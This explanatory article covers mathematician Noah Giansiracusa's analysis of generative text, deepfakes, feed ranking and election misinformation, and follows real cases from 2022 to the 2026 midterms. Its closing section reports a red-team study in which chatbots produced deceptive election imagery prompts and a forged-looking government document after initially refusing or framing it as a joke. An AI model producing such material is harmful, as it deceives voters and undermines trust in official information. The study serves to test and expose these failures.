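# Noah Giansiracusa on generative AI, deepfakes and the future of misinformation

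## Who is Noah Giansiracusa, and how do the tools he writes about work?

Noah Giansiracusa is a mathematician at Bentley University, a business school near Boston, who writes for general readers about the algorithms that sort, recommend and increasingly produce what people see online. Much of this writing concerns generative AI, which learns patterns from large collections of text, images, audio or video and then produces new material of the same kind. It can write a news report about an event that never happened, or show a president announcing a surrender he never made. Giansiracusa examines how much these tools add to the much older problem of false information.

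Giansiracusa began in pure mathematics. He took his PhD at Brown University and taught at Berkeley, the University of Georgia and Swarthmore College before moving to Bentley, where he set up a seminar on truth and lies in data and algorithms. The seminar contributed to his first book, *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* (2021), which assumes no knowledge of mathematics. Two of its nine chapters are about synthetic media. One covers machine-written headlines and articles and profile photos of nonexistent journalists, and the next covers deepfake video and its role in politics. Most of the others are about how falsehoods spread and who profits from them through YouTube's recommendations, Google's search results and advertising, and Facebook and Twitter feeds.

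Giansiracusa gave his fullest account of how the tools work a year later, in *The Mathematics of Misinformation* (2022), an article for fellow mathematicians. It appeared in the November issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it describes the field just before the general public began using such tools. In June 2023 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*, on the disinformation risks of the 2024 US campaign. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer at the center, wrote it with Giansiracusa.

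His second book, *Robin Hood Math* (2025), mostly teaches readers to use mathematics to their own advantage. The Publishers Weekly review cites its dissection of the *U.S. News and World Report* college rankings as an example. In October 2025, Amstat News announced that he would receive the 2026 Joint Policy Board for Mathematics Communications Award for his books, media work and public engagement on how algorithms affect society. The prize, backed by four American mathematical and statistical societies, goes to people who bring mathematics to non-mathematicians. The Mathematical Association of America's *JPBM Communications Award* page lists Martin Gardner, Roger Penrose and Nate Silver among the earlier winners.

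### What he means by "misinformation" and "deepfake"

In his 2021 book, Giansiracusa defines misinformation as false information that spreads "regardless of intent to mislead", and disinformation as information that is deliberately false or misleading. He treats "fake news" as a loose label for both. A forged article is therefore misinformation whoever posts it, and it is also disinformation if the person posting it knows it is forged. Readers can't look for an intent to mislead in a language model, a system that learns to predict the next word and can therefore write. Whether its false sentences are disinformation depends on the person who asked for them and what that person does next.

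In 2022 Giansiracusa observed that misinformation has no widely accepted definition, which he said was a large part of why it has been so hard to measure how much of it there is on a platform like Facebook.

Giansiracusa describes two meanings of "deepfake." The older complaint about deepfakes concerns video footage edited by neural networks, whether they swap a face, match the lips to new words, make one person's body follow another's movements, or synthesize speech. This editing puts a real person into a scene that never took place. People also use the word for lifelike photos of people who don't exist, which give fake accounts a face. He explains the two separately because they use different techniques.

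The term has since broadened. In their 2023 Brennan Center analysis, Panditharatne and Giansiracusa already refer to cloned voices as deepfake audio. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) define a deepfake by its effect, as media that AI has helped to make and that is plausible enough to create a false impression about "who did what, when, or where". A fabricated explosion with no people in it would qualify under this definition, though it fits neither of Giansiracusa's two meanings comfortably.

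### How GPT-3 writes

All of these tools are neural networks. A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and then applies a simple non-linear adjustment. The weights are the network's parameters. Training means running examples with known answers through the function, measuring the error in the output, and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. A network usually has far more parameters than inputs, and it is very hard to tell what any one parameter means.

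OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model in Giansiracusa's examples, in 2020. Each of its training examples is a passage of *n* words. The first *n* − 1 words are the input and the last word is the answer. To turn a document into examples, a window *n* words wide slides along it one word at a time, so a document of *m* words yields *m* − *n* + 1 of them. Giansiracusa takes the sentence "The dog likes to play fetch with me" and a window of six. The sentence has eight words and so gives three examples:

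1. From "The dog likes to play", predict "fetch".
2. From "dog likes to play fetch", predict "with".
3. From "likes to play fetch with", predict "me".

In his simplified telling, a wrong prediction leads to an adjustment of the parameters, and after a right one the window just moves on.

A language model can learn to predict the next word without human labeling because the text already contains the answer. This is called self-supervised learning. To train a network to recognize traffic lights, by contrast, people must first mark which photos contain them, which Giansiracusa notes is why website puzzles ask visitors to click on traffic lights. He considers self-supervised learning crucial because no team of human labelers could keep up with the quantity of text that convincing writing requires. GPT-3's training set included a massive number of web pages and scanned books, and all of Wikipedia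 made up only 0.5% of it.

By his figures, the computing for this training was a one-time expense of about $10 million. Afterwards anyone could generate text by typing a prompt into a web page, at about one cent per 10,000 words. At that rate a dollar bought a million words, or two thousand 500-word news articles.

The model writes by repeating what it did in training, which is to predict the next word from the text so far. It adds that word to the text and predicts again. Each prediction assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In Giansiracusa's example, the prompt "The dog likes to play" might give "fetch" 50%, "chase" 25% and "rough" 25%. If the model always took the most likely word, each prompt would have only one continuation. Models usually sample instead, drawing the word at random according to those probabilities, so "fetch" comes up about half the time and the other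 two about a quarter of the time each.

He also uses information theory to explain why always choosing the most probable word makes for dull prose. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, measured the information in an event of probability *p* as log(1/*p*), so the most probable word is always the least informative. With logarithms in base 2, "fetch" carries one bit and "chase" carries two.

Sampling also lets a user ask for several versions and keep the best, as Giansiracusa did when he tried GPT-3. He gave it the headline "Mathematician solves famed millennium problem". The version he kept reported that Andrew Wiles had found a new and simpler proof of the ABC conjecture, a real problem in number theory. The story was false, but plausible enough that he searched the web to check whether he had missed the news. It also contained other errors. The ABC conjecture is not one of the millennium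 problems, and the article described it as unsolved for more than 500 years while dating it to the 19th century, when it is actually from the late 20th. Many of the versions he discarded had mostly recycled old press coverage of a different proof, Grigori Perelman's of the Poincaré conjecture.

These errors follow from the training procedure, which only compares the word the model predicts with the word that came next in the text, even when the text is false. Giansiracusa wrote in 2022 that nowhere in the process "is truth prioritized over falsehood". A model trained this way will often produce true sentences, because much of what people write is true and the model learns its patterns, but the training objective doesn't reward accuracy. He was describing GPT-3 and similar models of the time, and he noted that researchers were already working to make such systems more factual.

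### How a face swap works

Of the many techniques for making deepfake video, Giansiracusa explains the face swap. He starts with the autoencoder, which he calls his favorite concept in deep learning. An autoencoder learns the seemingly pointless task of outputting a copy of its input.

The task becomes useful because the network has a bottleneck. Its layers narrow toward the middle and then widen again, so the picture has to pass through a much shorter list of numbers. A color image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, each with a red, green and blue intensity, for a total of 30,000 numbers. Suppose the narrowest layer holds 50. The first half of the network, the encoder, must then describe a face in 50 numbers, and the second half, the decoder, must rebuild all 30,000 from those 50. Giansiracusa compares this to zipping and unzipping a file, except that the network learns a compression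 method suited to the pictures it was trained on, rather than using one specified by a programmer.

That last detail makes the face swap possible. If the training pictures show many different people, the 50 numbers have to record what distinguishes them, roughly speaking, such as age, skin tone, hair and face shape. If the pictures all show the same person, the numbers can instead record whatever still varies, such as the angle of the head, how far the mouth is open, or whether the eyebrows are up. Giansiracusa warns that this description is "overly anthropomorphic". The features a network actually develops are much less recognizable to a human.

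Suppose a forger wants to put person A's face onto a film of person B. A film is a series of still images, and standard software can find the face in each one. The forger then needs to turn each picture of B's face into a picture of A's face with the same expression, at the same angle. To do this, the forger trains two autoencoders, one on pictures of A and one on pictures of B. They have separate decoders but share one encoder, so training either autoencoder changes the encoder for both.

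The two decoders must share an encoder because separate encoders would each produce their own code, and the number that measured a smile in one might measure the tilt of the head in the other. With a shared encoder, a number that measures the first person's smile also measures the second person's. If E is the encoder and A and B are the two decoders, training pushes A(E(*a*)) toward *a* for every picture *a* of the first person, and B(E(*b*)) toward *b* for every picture *b* of the second. To make the swap, the forger encodes each frame *b* of the second person and feeds the result to the first person's decoder, which produces A(E(*b*)). If the second person was looking left with a big smile, the output shows the first person doing the same.

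The method needs a separate decoder for each person, so each new face requires pictures of that person and more training. This limited who could use the method and against whom, and *Além do Desempenho* (2026), a Brazilian study of deepfake detectors, identifies it as the reason the method scaled badly. Later systems removed the requirement. *Why Fake?* (2026) cites SimSwap, which can swap faces that were not in its training data. The method also works frame by frame, so neighboring frames may not match, and Gazis and colleagues list unsteady lighting, lip motion and eye movement among the faults that can give a fake video away.

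### Faces that belong to nobody

Deepfake photos of the second kind come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator produces images. The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real photos from the training set, and classifies each as real or fake. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters so that it detects more fakes, and the generator's so that more of its images are classified as real. Both networks perform terribly at first. As one improves, the other's task gets harder, and if all goes well the generator ends up producing images that look like real photographs. A GAN trained on human faces produces profile pictures, and the same method works on other kinds of data.

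Giansiracusa likes the idea but cautions against taking the picture of a duel too literally, because what the two networks learn, and how they learn it, usually doesn't resemble human learning. Ideally, training would settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network could do better by changing only its own strategy, but he cites a 2020 result by Farzan Farnia and Asuman Ozdaglar that GANs do not always have one.

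People running fake accounts use invented faces instead of stealing photos from the internet because anyone can trace a stolen photo with a reverse image search, and an invented face has no original to find. Reverse image search commonly relies on an autoencoder. Comparing two images pixel by pixel works badly, since a slight crop or rotation changes nearly every number, but the short codes in the middle of the network barely change under such edits. The search engine therefore encodes every picture on the web and looks for the codes closest to that of the query.

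These were the methods of 2020 to 2022. Today's image and video generators mostly use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time until it can turn pure noise into a new image, usually guided by a text prompt. Many of them still use an autoencoder to compress images into codes. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes how running diffusion on these codes instead of raw pixels reduced the computation needed. The face swap processed video frame by frame, but systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 process the whole sequence at once, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025).

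## How much did he expect synthetic text and deepfakes to add to misinformation?

In 2022 Giansiracusa wrote that language models had so far perhaps added less to misinformation than many people had feared, though he also described how they could still do harm. The fear had peaked in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and it seemed that anyone would soon be able to produce unlimited false news easily. Giansiracusa had sounded more alarmed in 2021. In Bentley's article about his first book, he spoke of "a technological arms race", set off by the platforms, that made false stories faster and more influential.

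### Why cheap writing had not brought a flood

Giansiracusa's 2022 argument starts from cost. Most fake news is low in quality and people could already write it cheaply by hand, so a machine that writes it for almost nothing saves little money. In his first book, he reports that blogs in the mid-2000s often paid their writers five or ten dollars a post. Advertising income depended on views and clicks, which a false post could earn as easily as a true one, and the pressure to publish constantly left writers little time to check facts.

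He then suggests that the bottleneck is writing something that will go viral, which in 2022 still took "more of a human touch". If he was right on both points, making text easier to produce would mostly add articles that few people read.

His own trial of GPT-3 fits this. The false report it wrote about Andrew Wiles was convincing, but it was the best of several versions, and it was unlikely to spread beyond people who care about number theory.

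Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, had argued along similar lines in a letter to the journal Inference (2021). By May 2020, 28% of Americans believed that Bill Gates was planning to use the pandemic to bring in compulsory vaccines with tracking microchips, and Farid pointed out that this idea had spread through simple social media posts, without synthetic media. The videos in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed drunk were cheap fakes, made by slowing real footage by 25% so that she slurred. The Atlantic Council (2024) quotes an August 2024 report in which Microsoft found that many influence operations had tried AI and then gone back to simple edits, misdescribed material and trusted logos on false information.

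The argument is incomplete, though. If nobody can predict which story will go viral, the obvious strategy is to try a great many, and cheap text makes that affordable. Suppose, with made-up odds, that one false story in 10,000 takes off. At five dollars per human-written story, each success costs $50,000. At the GPT-3 price Giansiracusa gives, 10,000 stories of 500 words cost five dollars. This comparison favors GPT-3, because it assumes that its stories catch on as often as a person's and leaves out the cost of reaching an audience, but the difference is large enough that the cost of writing still matters.

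Giansiracusa warned that troll farms, which pay people to post under false identities, could mass-produce false stories and run large experiments to learn what goes viral, "with unprecedented precision and scale". He did not estimate how likely this was.

### How a feed decides what spreads

Such experiments would be testing the ranking system of a social media platform as much as its users. Giansiracusa reconstructs Facebook's system from a company blog post. For each user, Facebook collects the posts that this person could see, from friends, groups and pages. Neural networks then predict the probability that the user will like each post, comment on it, share it, and so on. If these probabilities are *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ᵣ, and Facebook gives each kind of reaction a weight *w*ᵢ, then the value of the post to that user is

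*v* = Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ᵣ*q*ᵣ

After a few adjustments, the posts appear in order of *v*, highest first.

Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which a comment or a share counts five times as much as a like:

| | Weight | Probability for a true post | Probability for a false post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
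| **Value *v*** | | **0.20** | **0.60** |

The true post scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, and the false post scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.60. The false post ranks well above the true one, although the user is only half as likely to like it, because the weights raise the scores of posts that people argue about and pass on.

The sum has no term for whether a person or a language model wrote the post, so machine writing raises the score only if it makes people more likely to react. The score does depend on which account posts, since Facebook gives more weight to posts from close friends. Facebook also predicts the probability that a post breaks its rules and gives this a negative weight. With an invented weight of −10 and a 4% predicted chance of a violation, the false post's score would drop to 0.20, the same as the true post's. But the rules covered only certain forms of misinformation,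 so many false posts would lose little or nothing this way.

The weights a platform uses to rank posts can therefore matter more than who or what wrote them, and changing those weights affects posts by trolls and language models alike. Facebook at first counted an angry reaction as five likes, but later cut its weight to zero because angry reactions were associated with polarizing content and misinformation. According to internal research that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, strongly reducing the weight of posts that had come through long chains of reshares would cut misinformation on civic topics by about 25% for links and about 50% for photos.

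Falsehoods spread widely on social media long before GPT-3. Giansiracusa cites a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who followed more than 100,000 stories on Twitter over ten years. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. He adds that the study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, a caveat people often leave out when they cite the result, and that fact-checkers rarely examine news that is obviously true.

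A publisher of false stories exploits the ranking system by having bots like, share and comment on a new post. The platform's algorithm counts this activity as real interest and shows the post to more people. If the story is controversial, many of them react, and the algorithm widens the audience again. The fake reactions inflate the early estimates of *q* in the formula, and the real ones then keep the estimates high. A weak story can therefore get through the virality bottleneck without any improvement to the writing.

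### What humanlike bots and endless variation add

Giansiracusa also worried that GPT-3 could run bots that seem more human. He and Panditharatne repeated the point in the 2023 Brennan Center analysis, warning of bot accounts with "near human-level conversational abilities", at vast scale and for little money. *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video?*, by Kennedy, quotes Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue as saying that previously "you had to pick between scale or quality". Human troll farms produced better quality than bots but at a smaller scale.

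The best evidence on what people did with these tools comes from interviews. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues spoke to 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 national elections. In Taiwan they interviewed "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed people who make political content for a living, which is much rarer in this literature.

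Several of these people used AI to vary their text. Campaigns had long pushed a message by having many accounts post the same text, known online as copypasta, but identical posts are easy to spot. An Indian influencer told the researchers that fact-checkers notice when the captions behind a trending hashtag repeat, and that ChatGPT supplies more varied words and ideas than a hired writer does. The researchers call this AI-varied text AIPasta. Operators in India still paid people to post because that labor was cheap. The language model had therefore taken over the writing, which Giansiracusa already considered cheap, and it was useful because varied text is harder to catch, a benefit his cost argument leaves out.

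AIPasta may also be more convincing than copied text. Daepp and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saloni Dash and others in which people were significantly more likely to mistake it for a real social consensus. The Policy Center for the New South expects AI-run accounts to go further by joining groups, staying active for long periods and adjusting their comments to the replies they get, until a fringe idea looks like the majority view. The experiment gives this forecast some support.

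This matters for the bottleneck argument because a few hundred forgettable comments under other people's posts could create a false consensus without any post going viral. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so much junk traffic that real visitors can't get through. In Taiwan, the researchers heard about bursts of AIPasta after a government alert about a satellite launch passing overhead mistakenly called it a missile in the English translation. The bursts were meant to crowd out other accounts of what was happening.

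Drawing on their interviews, Daepp and colleagues also write that AI let content farms, which build audiences to sell advertising or access to those audiences, test a wider range of messages on different users. This is a modest version of the experiments Giansiracusa warned about in 2022. The study doesn't measure how well the testing worked, or whether any of this changed what voters believed. Most interviewees were experts or insiders, and the researchers interviewed no content creators in Taiwan.

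Distribution still seems to be the bottleneck for operations that need a wide audience. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Entries Tagged "deepfake"*, quotes a report on PRISONBREAK, an influence operation on X. Its posts drew limited organic engagement, and the operators seeded them into large X communities and may have paid for promotion. Indian campaigns had similar options, according to Daepp and colleagues, and could hire influencers, pay content farms or message voters directly. These cases are consistent with Giansiracusa's claim that distribution is harder than writing. They seem to weaken his suggestion that going viral takes a human touch, since a group with money can buy an audience for a dull post.

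### The Zelensky deepfake

Video seemed more dangerous than text, because people are used to treating it as evidence. On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, answered "Alas, yes" when asked in a *UVA Today* Q&A whether this might be the pivotal moment experts had been fearing.

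Giansiracusa, who discussed the video on a Slate podcast that month, was calmer. He wrote later in 2022 that it was low quality and deceived few people, and that Zelensky declared it fake almost immediately. Fortune (2022) similarly reported that Ukrainians ridiculed the poor picture and sound, and that Zelensky dismissed the video as a "childish provocation".

The poor quality of deepfakes was only ever going to protect people temporarily. In June 2025 the British fact-checking organization Full Fact examined a speech of more than 25 minutes in which Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler, seemed to attack Western media for their portrayal of Africa. Experts told Full Fact that the video was probably a deepfake, according to *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025). One copy on Facebook had 626,000 likes. The case shows that a probable deepfake can reach a huge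 audience, though the likes don't prove that viewers believed the footage. Many people may have liked the message without much caring whether Traoré had delivered it.

Daepp and colleagues offer a different explanation for why deceptive deepfakes of politicians were fairly rare in the places they studied. Indian creators feared defamation suits and arrest, and influencers feared losing the reputation that brought them work. Many deliberately made their use of AI obvious. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team made one image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real, and that it still conveyed the message. Such an image can be propaganda without being misinformation, because it doesn't depend on anyone believing that it shows a real event.

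Legal and reputational risks do little to restrain anonymous accounts or foreign governments, and whoever made the Zelensky video would have faced little of either. Context can still expose their fakes. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognized a fake video of an American member of Congress backing a Taiwanese party because a real statement of that kind would have caused an outcry in the *New York Times* and on CNN. The researchers found that deceptive deepfakes were largely confined to short periods when events moved quickly and people disagreed about what was true, such as border clashes and media blackouts before elections. The first weeks of an invasion are also such a period, and Zelensky's reply mattered because it gave Ukrainians something to check the video against before they could come to believe it.

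### When people doubt a real video

That remedy depends on a leader who can appear in public and be believed. In his 2021 chapter on deepfakes, Giansiracusa had already called the problem "double-pronged" because fake videos make people believe in events that never happened, and people also falsely call real videos deepfakes. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, in *Deep Fakes* (2019), named the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician caught on camera can say the recording is fake. Farid, in his letter to Inference, thought this excuse was perhaps a more serious threat than the fakes themselves.

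Writers on deepfakes cite the case of Gabon most often. President Ali Bongo left the country for medical treatment in October 2018 and stayed out of sight for months, and some people said he was dead. On December 9 the vice president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke but was in good shape. The government then released a video of Bongo giving his New Year's address, but the video made matters worse, as Mother Jones reported in *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video* (2019). His face seemed rigid, and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him for president, argued that the video was a deepfake. A week after its release, soldiers attempted a coup that failed, citing the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president.

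Farid told Mother Jones that something didn't look right, but he couldn't be sure the video was a deepfake. Deeptrace Labs, a company that detects fake videos, thought it wasn't one but was also unsure. The environmental activist Marc Ona Essangui, who believed the government was hiding the state of Bongo's health, thought the man in the video really was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the changes. Later forensic analysis found no sign of a deepfake, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, which attributes Bongo's appearance to some mix of makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

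Most likely, a real video helped set off a coup attempt, partly because people knew deepfakes existed. But it's an awkward example of the liar's dividend, because Moubamba may well have believed what he said, and nobody was calling the video fake to escape blame for something it showed. The government had also earned much of the suspicion. It had given vague and sometimes conflicting statements for months, and the ruling party had a motive to hide a serious illness, since under the constitution a finding that the president was unfit would have forced an election within 60 days. Deepfakes gave people a specific reason to reject the video, but many were ready to reject it anyway.

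In Ukraine, Zelensky could discredit a fake by appearing in person, and people trusted what he said. In Gabon, by contrast, the disputed video was the official proof that the president was well, and the government had no more credible evidence to support it.

### When the official source alters the picture

A case from January 2026 challenges this reliance on official sources more than anything Giansiracusa discussed in 2022. In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, Huamani (2026) reports that the account of Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photo of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The official White House account then posted an altered version in which Levy Armstrong was crying. When critics objected, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, replied that the "memes will continue".

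The White House had posted AI images before, but most were cartoonish, like the ones that Indian consultants deliberately made easy to recognize as AI. This one was realistic. David Rand of Cornell University told Huamani that calling the image a meme looked like an attempt to deflect criticism by passing it off as a joke.

None of the obstacles that had held back earlier fakes applied. The White House has a vast audience, so it didn't need bots to get the picture seen, and it has an authority that anonymous troll farms lack. The criticism may even have helped the picture spread. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Huamani that a fierce reaction helps a post go viral, which fits the scoring formula, since it counts outraged comments like any others. There was no higher official source to issue a correction. People could catch the alteration because a second government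 account had already posted the original.

Gavin Wilde (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that the best backstops against deepfakes are institutional rather than digital. The Zelensky case supports him. The Levy Armstrong photo suggests that a government can't be the only such institution, and that courts, newsrooms and archives need their own copies of the evidence. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that posts like this erode the trust people should be able to place in federal information. The next time someone fakes a video of an American official, a White House denial would therefore carry less weight than Zelensky's did, even if it were true.

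## What did he warn about elections, and what happened?

In June 2023, seven months after writing that language models had perhaps done less harm than people feared, Giansiracusa published a much more worried analysis with Mekela Panditharatne for the Brennan Center. It opens with a recording in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, seems to play down police killings, saying that in his day nobody much minded when a single officer had killed 17 or 18 people. Vallas never said this. Someone had probably made the recording with generative AI, and it drew thousands of views just before the city voted in February 2023. Giansiracusa and Panditharatne thought it signaled "a new era in elections".

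Another of their cases, which reached far more people, was an AI-generated video of President Biden announcing a national draft to help Ukraine. It first circulated with an explanation that it was a deepfake, but later copies left that out, and a misleading tweet about it got more than 8 million views. People were misled because someone removed the context, which is also how many cheap fakes work.

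### The six warnings

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa thought elections were especially exposed because the same election lies recur, and they called this a potential "ticking time bomb". Generative AI works best when the material a user wants resembles its training data. That data already held plenty of examples, because claims about insecure voting machines and crooked mail ballots return in every American election, along with misleading photos of discarded ballots.

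They also expected disinformation campaigns to get much cheaper. In 2016, Russian state-affiliated organizations employed hundreds of people and had more than $1 million a month to try to influence the US presidential election. With generative AI, a similar or larger effort would need a fraction of the staff and could avoid the mistranslations and bungled idioms that had made earlier Russian posts look suspicious.

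He also warned that such a campaign could publish millions of posts to make a false story look widely believed, or send election offices a wave of comments from invented constituents. A researcher had already fooled Idaho officials this way in 2019, using a forerunner of ChatGPT. The campaign could also run chatbots that tailor a conversation to each voter and change tactics as the voter replies.

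The fifth danger can arise without anyone meaning harm. A voter might ask a chatbot a question and get an invented answer, with footnotes to articles that don't exist. The last danger is that voters see so much fake material that they stop trusting accurate sources too, including election officials. The authors use the Gabon video to explain how this could happen.

### Had he changed his mind?

The technology had changed by mid-2023. Many people had been talking to a language model regularly since the release of ChatGPT. Anyone could type a prompt and get a lifelike image of nearly anything, not only a face, and voice cloning needed very little recorded speech. Giansiracusa's two views are consistent, because his 2022 verdict was about GPT-3 and the record up to then, while the 2023 text is about what could happen next.

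Some of the dangers appear in both texts, especially humanlike bots and deception on a huge scale. But the 2023 analysis leaves out his main reason for calm, which was that making a story go viral is harder than writing one. It predicts more "viral moments" without explaining why AI would make a story catch on. The texts also differ on cost. In 2022 he thought AI saved little money because people already wrote fake news cheaply. The 2023 analysis describes large savings because it compares AI with a staff of hundreds instead of a single blogger. Both can be right, but they give very different impressions of the risk.

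Co-authorship may explain part of the difference. Panditharatne is a lawyer who works on democracy, and the piece ends with a long list of safeguards for governments, AI developers and platforms to adopt. A policy institute that wants Congress to act has more reason to dwell on what could go wrong than a writer explaining the mathematics to other mathematicians. But outsiders can't tell who wrote which sentence, and Giansiracusa put his name to the whole piece.

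A search found no comments of his own on elections from 2024 to 2026, so it is unknown whether he still holds the 2023 view. Panditharatne returned to the subject without him in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), written with Norden and colleagues.

Most of the warnings are about what "could" happen, and a single case is enough to make such a claim true. A more useful test is whether it happened on a scale that mattered.

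### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they checked this prediction against all 78 cases in a WIRED database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They asked whether the maker in each case meant to deceive and, if so, estimated how much similar content would have cost to make without AI.

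Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The largest group of these came from campaigns trying to improve their own material, and one California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. In each of the 39 deceptive cases, a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. One supposed AI video starred a hired actor. They also cite the News Literacy Project, whose records of misinformation about the 2024 US election contain seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes.

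They apply the same reasoning to the best-known American case, a robocall in which a clone of Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it. Rules against such calls already existed, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million.

The cost estimate addresses only part of the 2023 warning, because Panditharatne and Giansiracusa were worried about scale. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but ten thousand videos at that price would cost millions. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the database may be missing many cases, though they add that other lists are short too. The German Marshall Fund's has 133 entries going back to September 2023.

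In the broader review, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collected no new data but tested the common fears against existing research. They break the fear of a flood of AI-generated misinformation into three steps: AI must help people who spread falsehoods more than it helps honest publishers, voters must see the result, and it must influence them. They grant the first step for the sake of argument. They see the second as the main obstacle because attention is limited and voters already get more political messages than they can absorb.

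Their evidence on the third step comes mostly from ordinary campaigning. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. If professional campaigns achieve so little, a forged video from an unknown account probably won't do much better. Both reviews add that people mostly seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so more falsehoods don't change many minds.

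This research could still miss a real effect. A fake good enough to go unnoticed never enters a database. The experiments last for weeks or months, so they wouldn't detect a loss of trust that builds over several elections. An average effect close to zero could also hide one large enough to tip a very close race. The Atlantic Council wrote in October 2024 that there were almost certainly foreign AI operations that nobody had discovered yet, and The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls the effect on the US presidential result difficult to quantify. These are good reasons to keep measuring, but they aren't evidence of harm, since the same could be said of any unseen effect. Based on the two reviews, it is unlikely that AI fakes decided a national election in 2024, but slower harms remain possible.

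### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 American campaigns were using far more AI in their advertising. Campaigns and their allies had run at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). In October the project counted 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). The final spending total was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

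Some of these ads showed scenes that never happened. One had Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards reading "Death to America", and another showed a Republican primary candidate in Florida hosting a party with Iranian leaders. Rogelberg (2026) reported in October, in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa had anticipated this use. Their analysis mentions an AI video about imagined crises in a second Biden term, which the Republican National Committee released in April 2023.

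The October figures work out to about $620,000 per ad. AI may have made the pictures almost free, but campaigns still had to pay for people to see them, so distribution was still the bottleneck.

After the vote, NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the ads hadn't worked. Republicans had taken heavy losses, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas. Results like these are weak evidence on their own. Opponents may have targeted Talarico because he was doing well, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. But if AI advertising were decisive, Republicans should have done better, since they made nine-tenths of it.

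### How each warning fared

The training-data warning was half right. The Brennan Center tested it in 2026, and Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. His team posed as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories and kept pressing chatbots to agree. Every chatbot disputed every theory, which surprised Norden, who had feared they would give in. The repetition that worried Panditharatne and Giansiracusa may have helped, because a lot of material debunks old lies. A new false claim made on election night would be a harder test.

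The chatbots did worse when the researchers asked for fake evidence. Most refused to write a hundred prompts for deceptive images, but Grok wrote them. Every AI tool the team then tried produced at least some deceptive material, often very convincing. One version of ChatGPT refused to forge a federal document about a fraud cover-up but offered a joke document from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". Another version of ChatGPT then changed the department's name to Homeland Security in a second.

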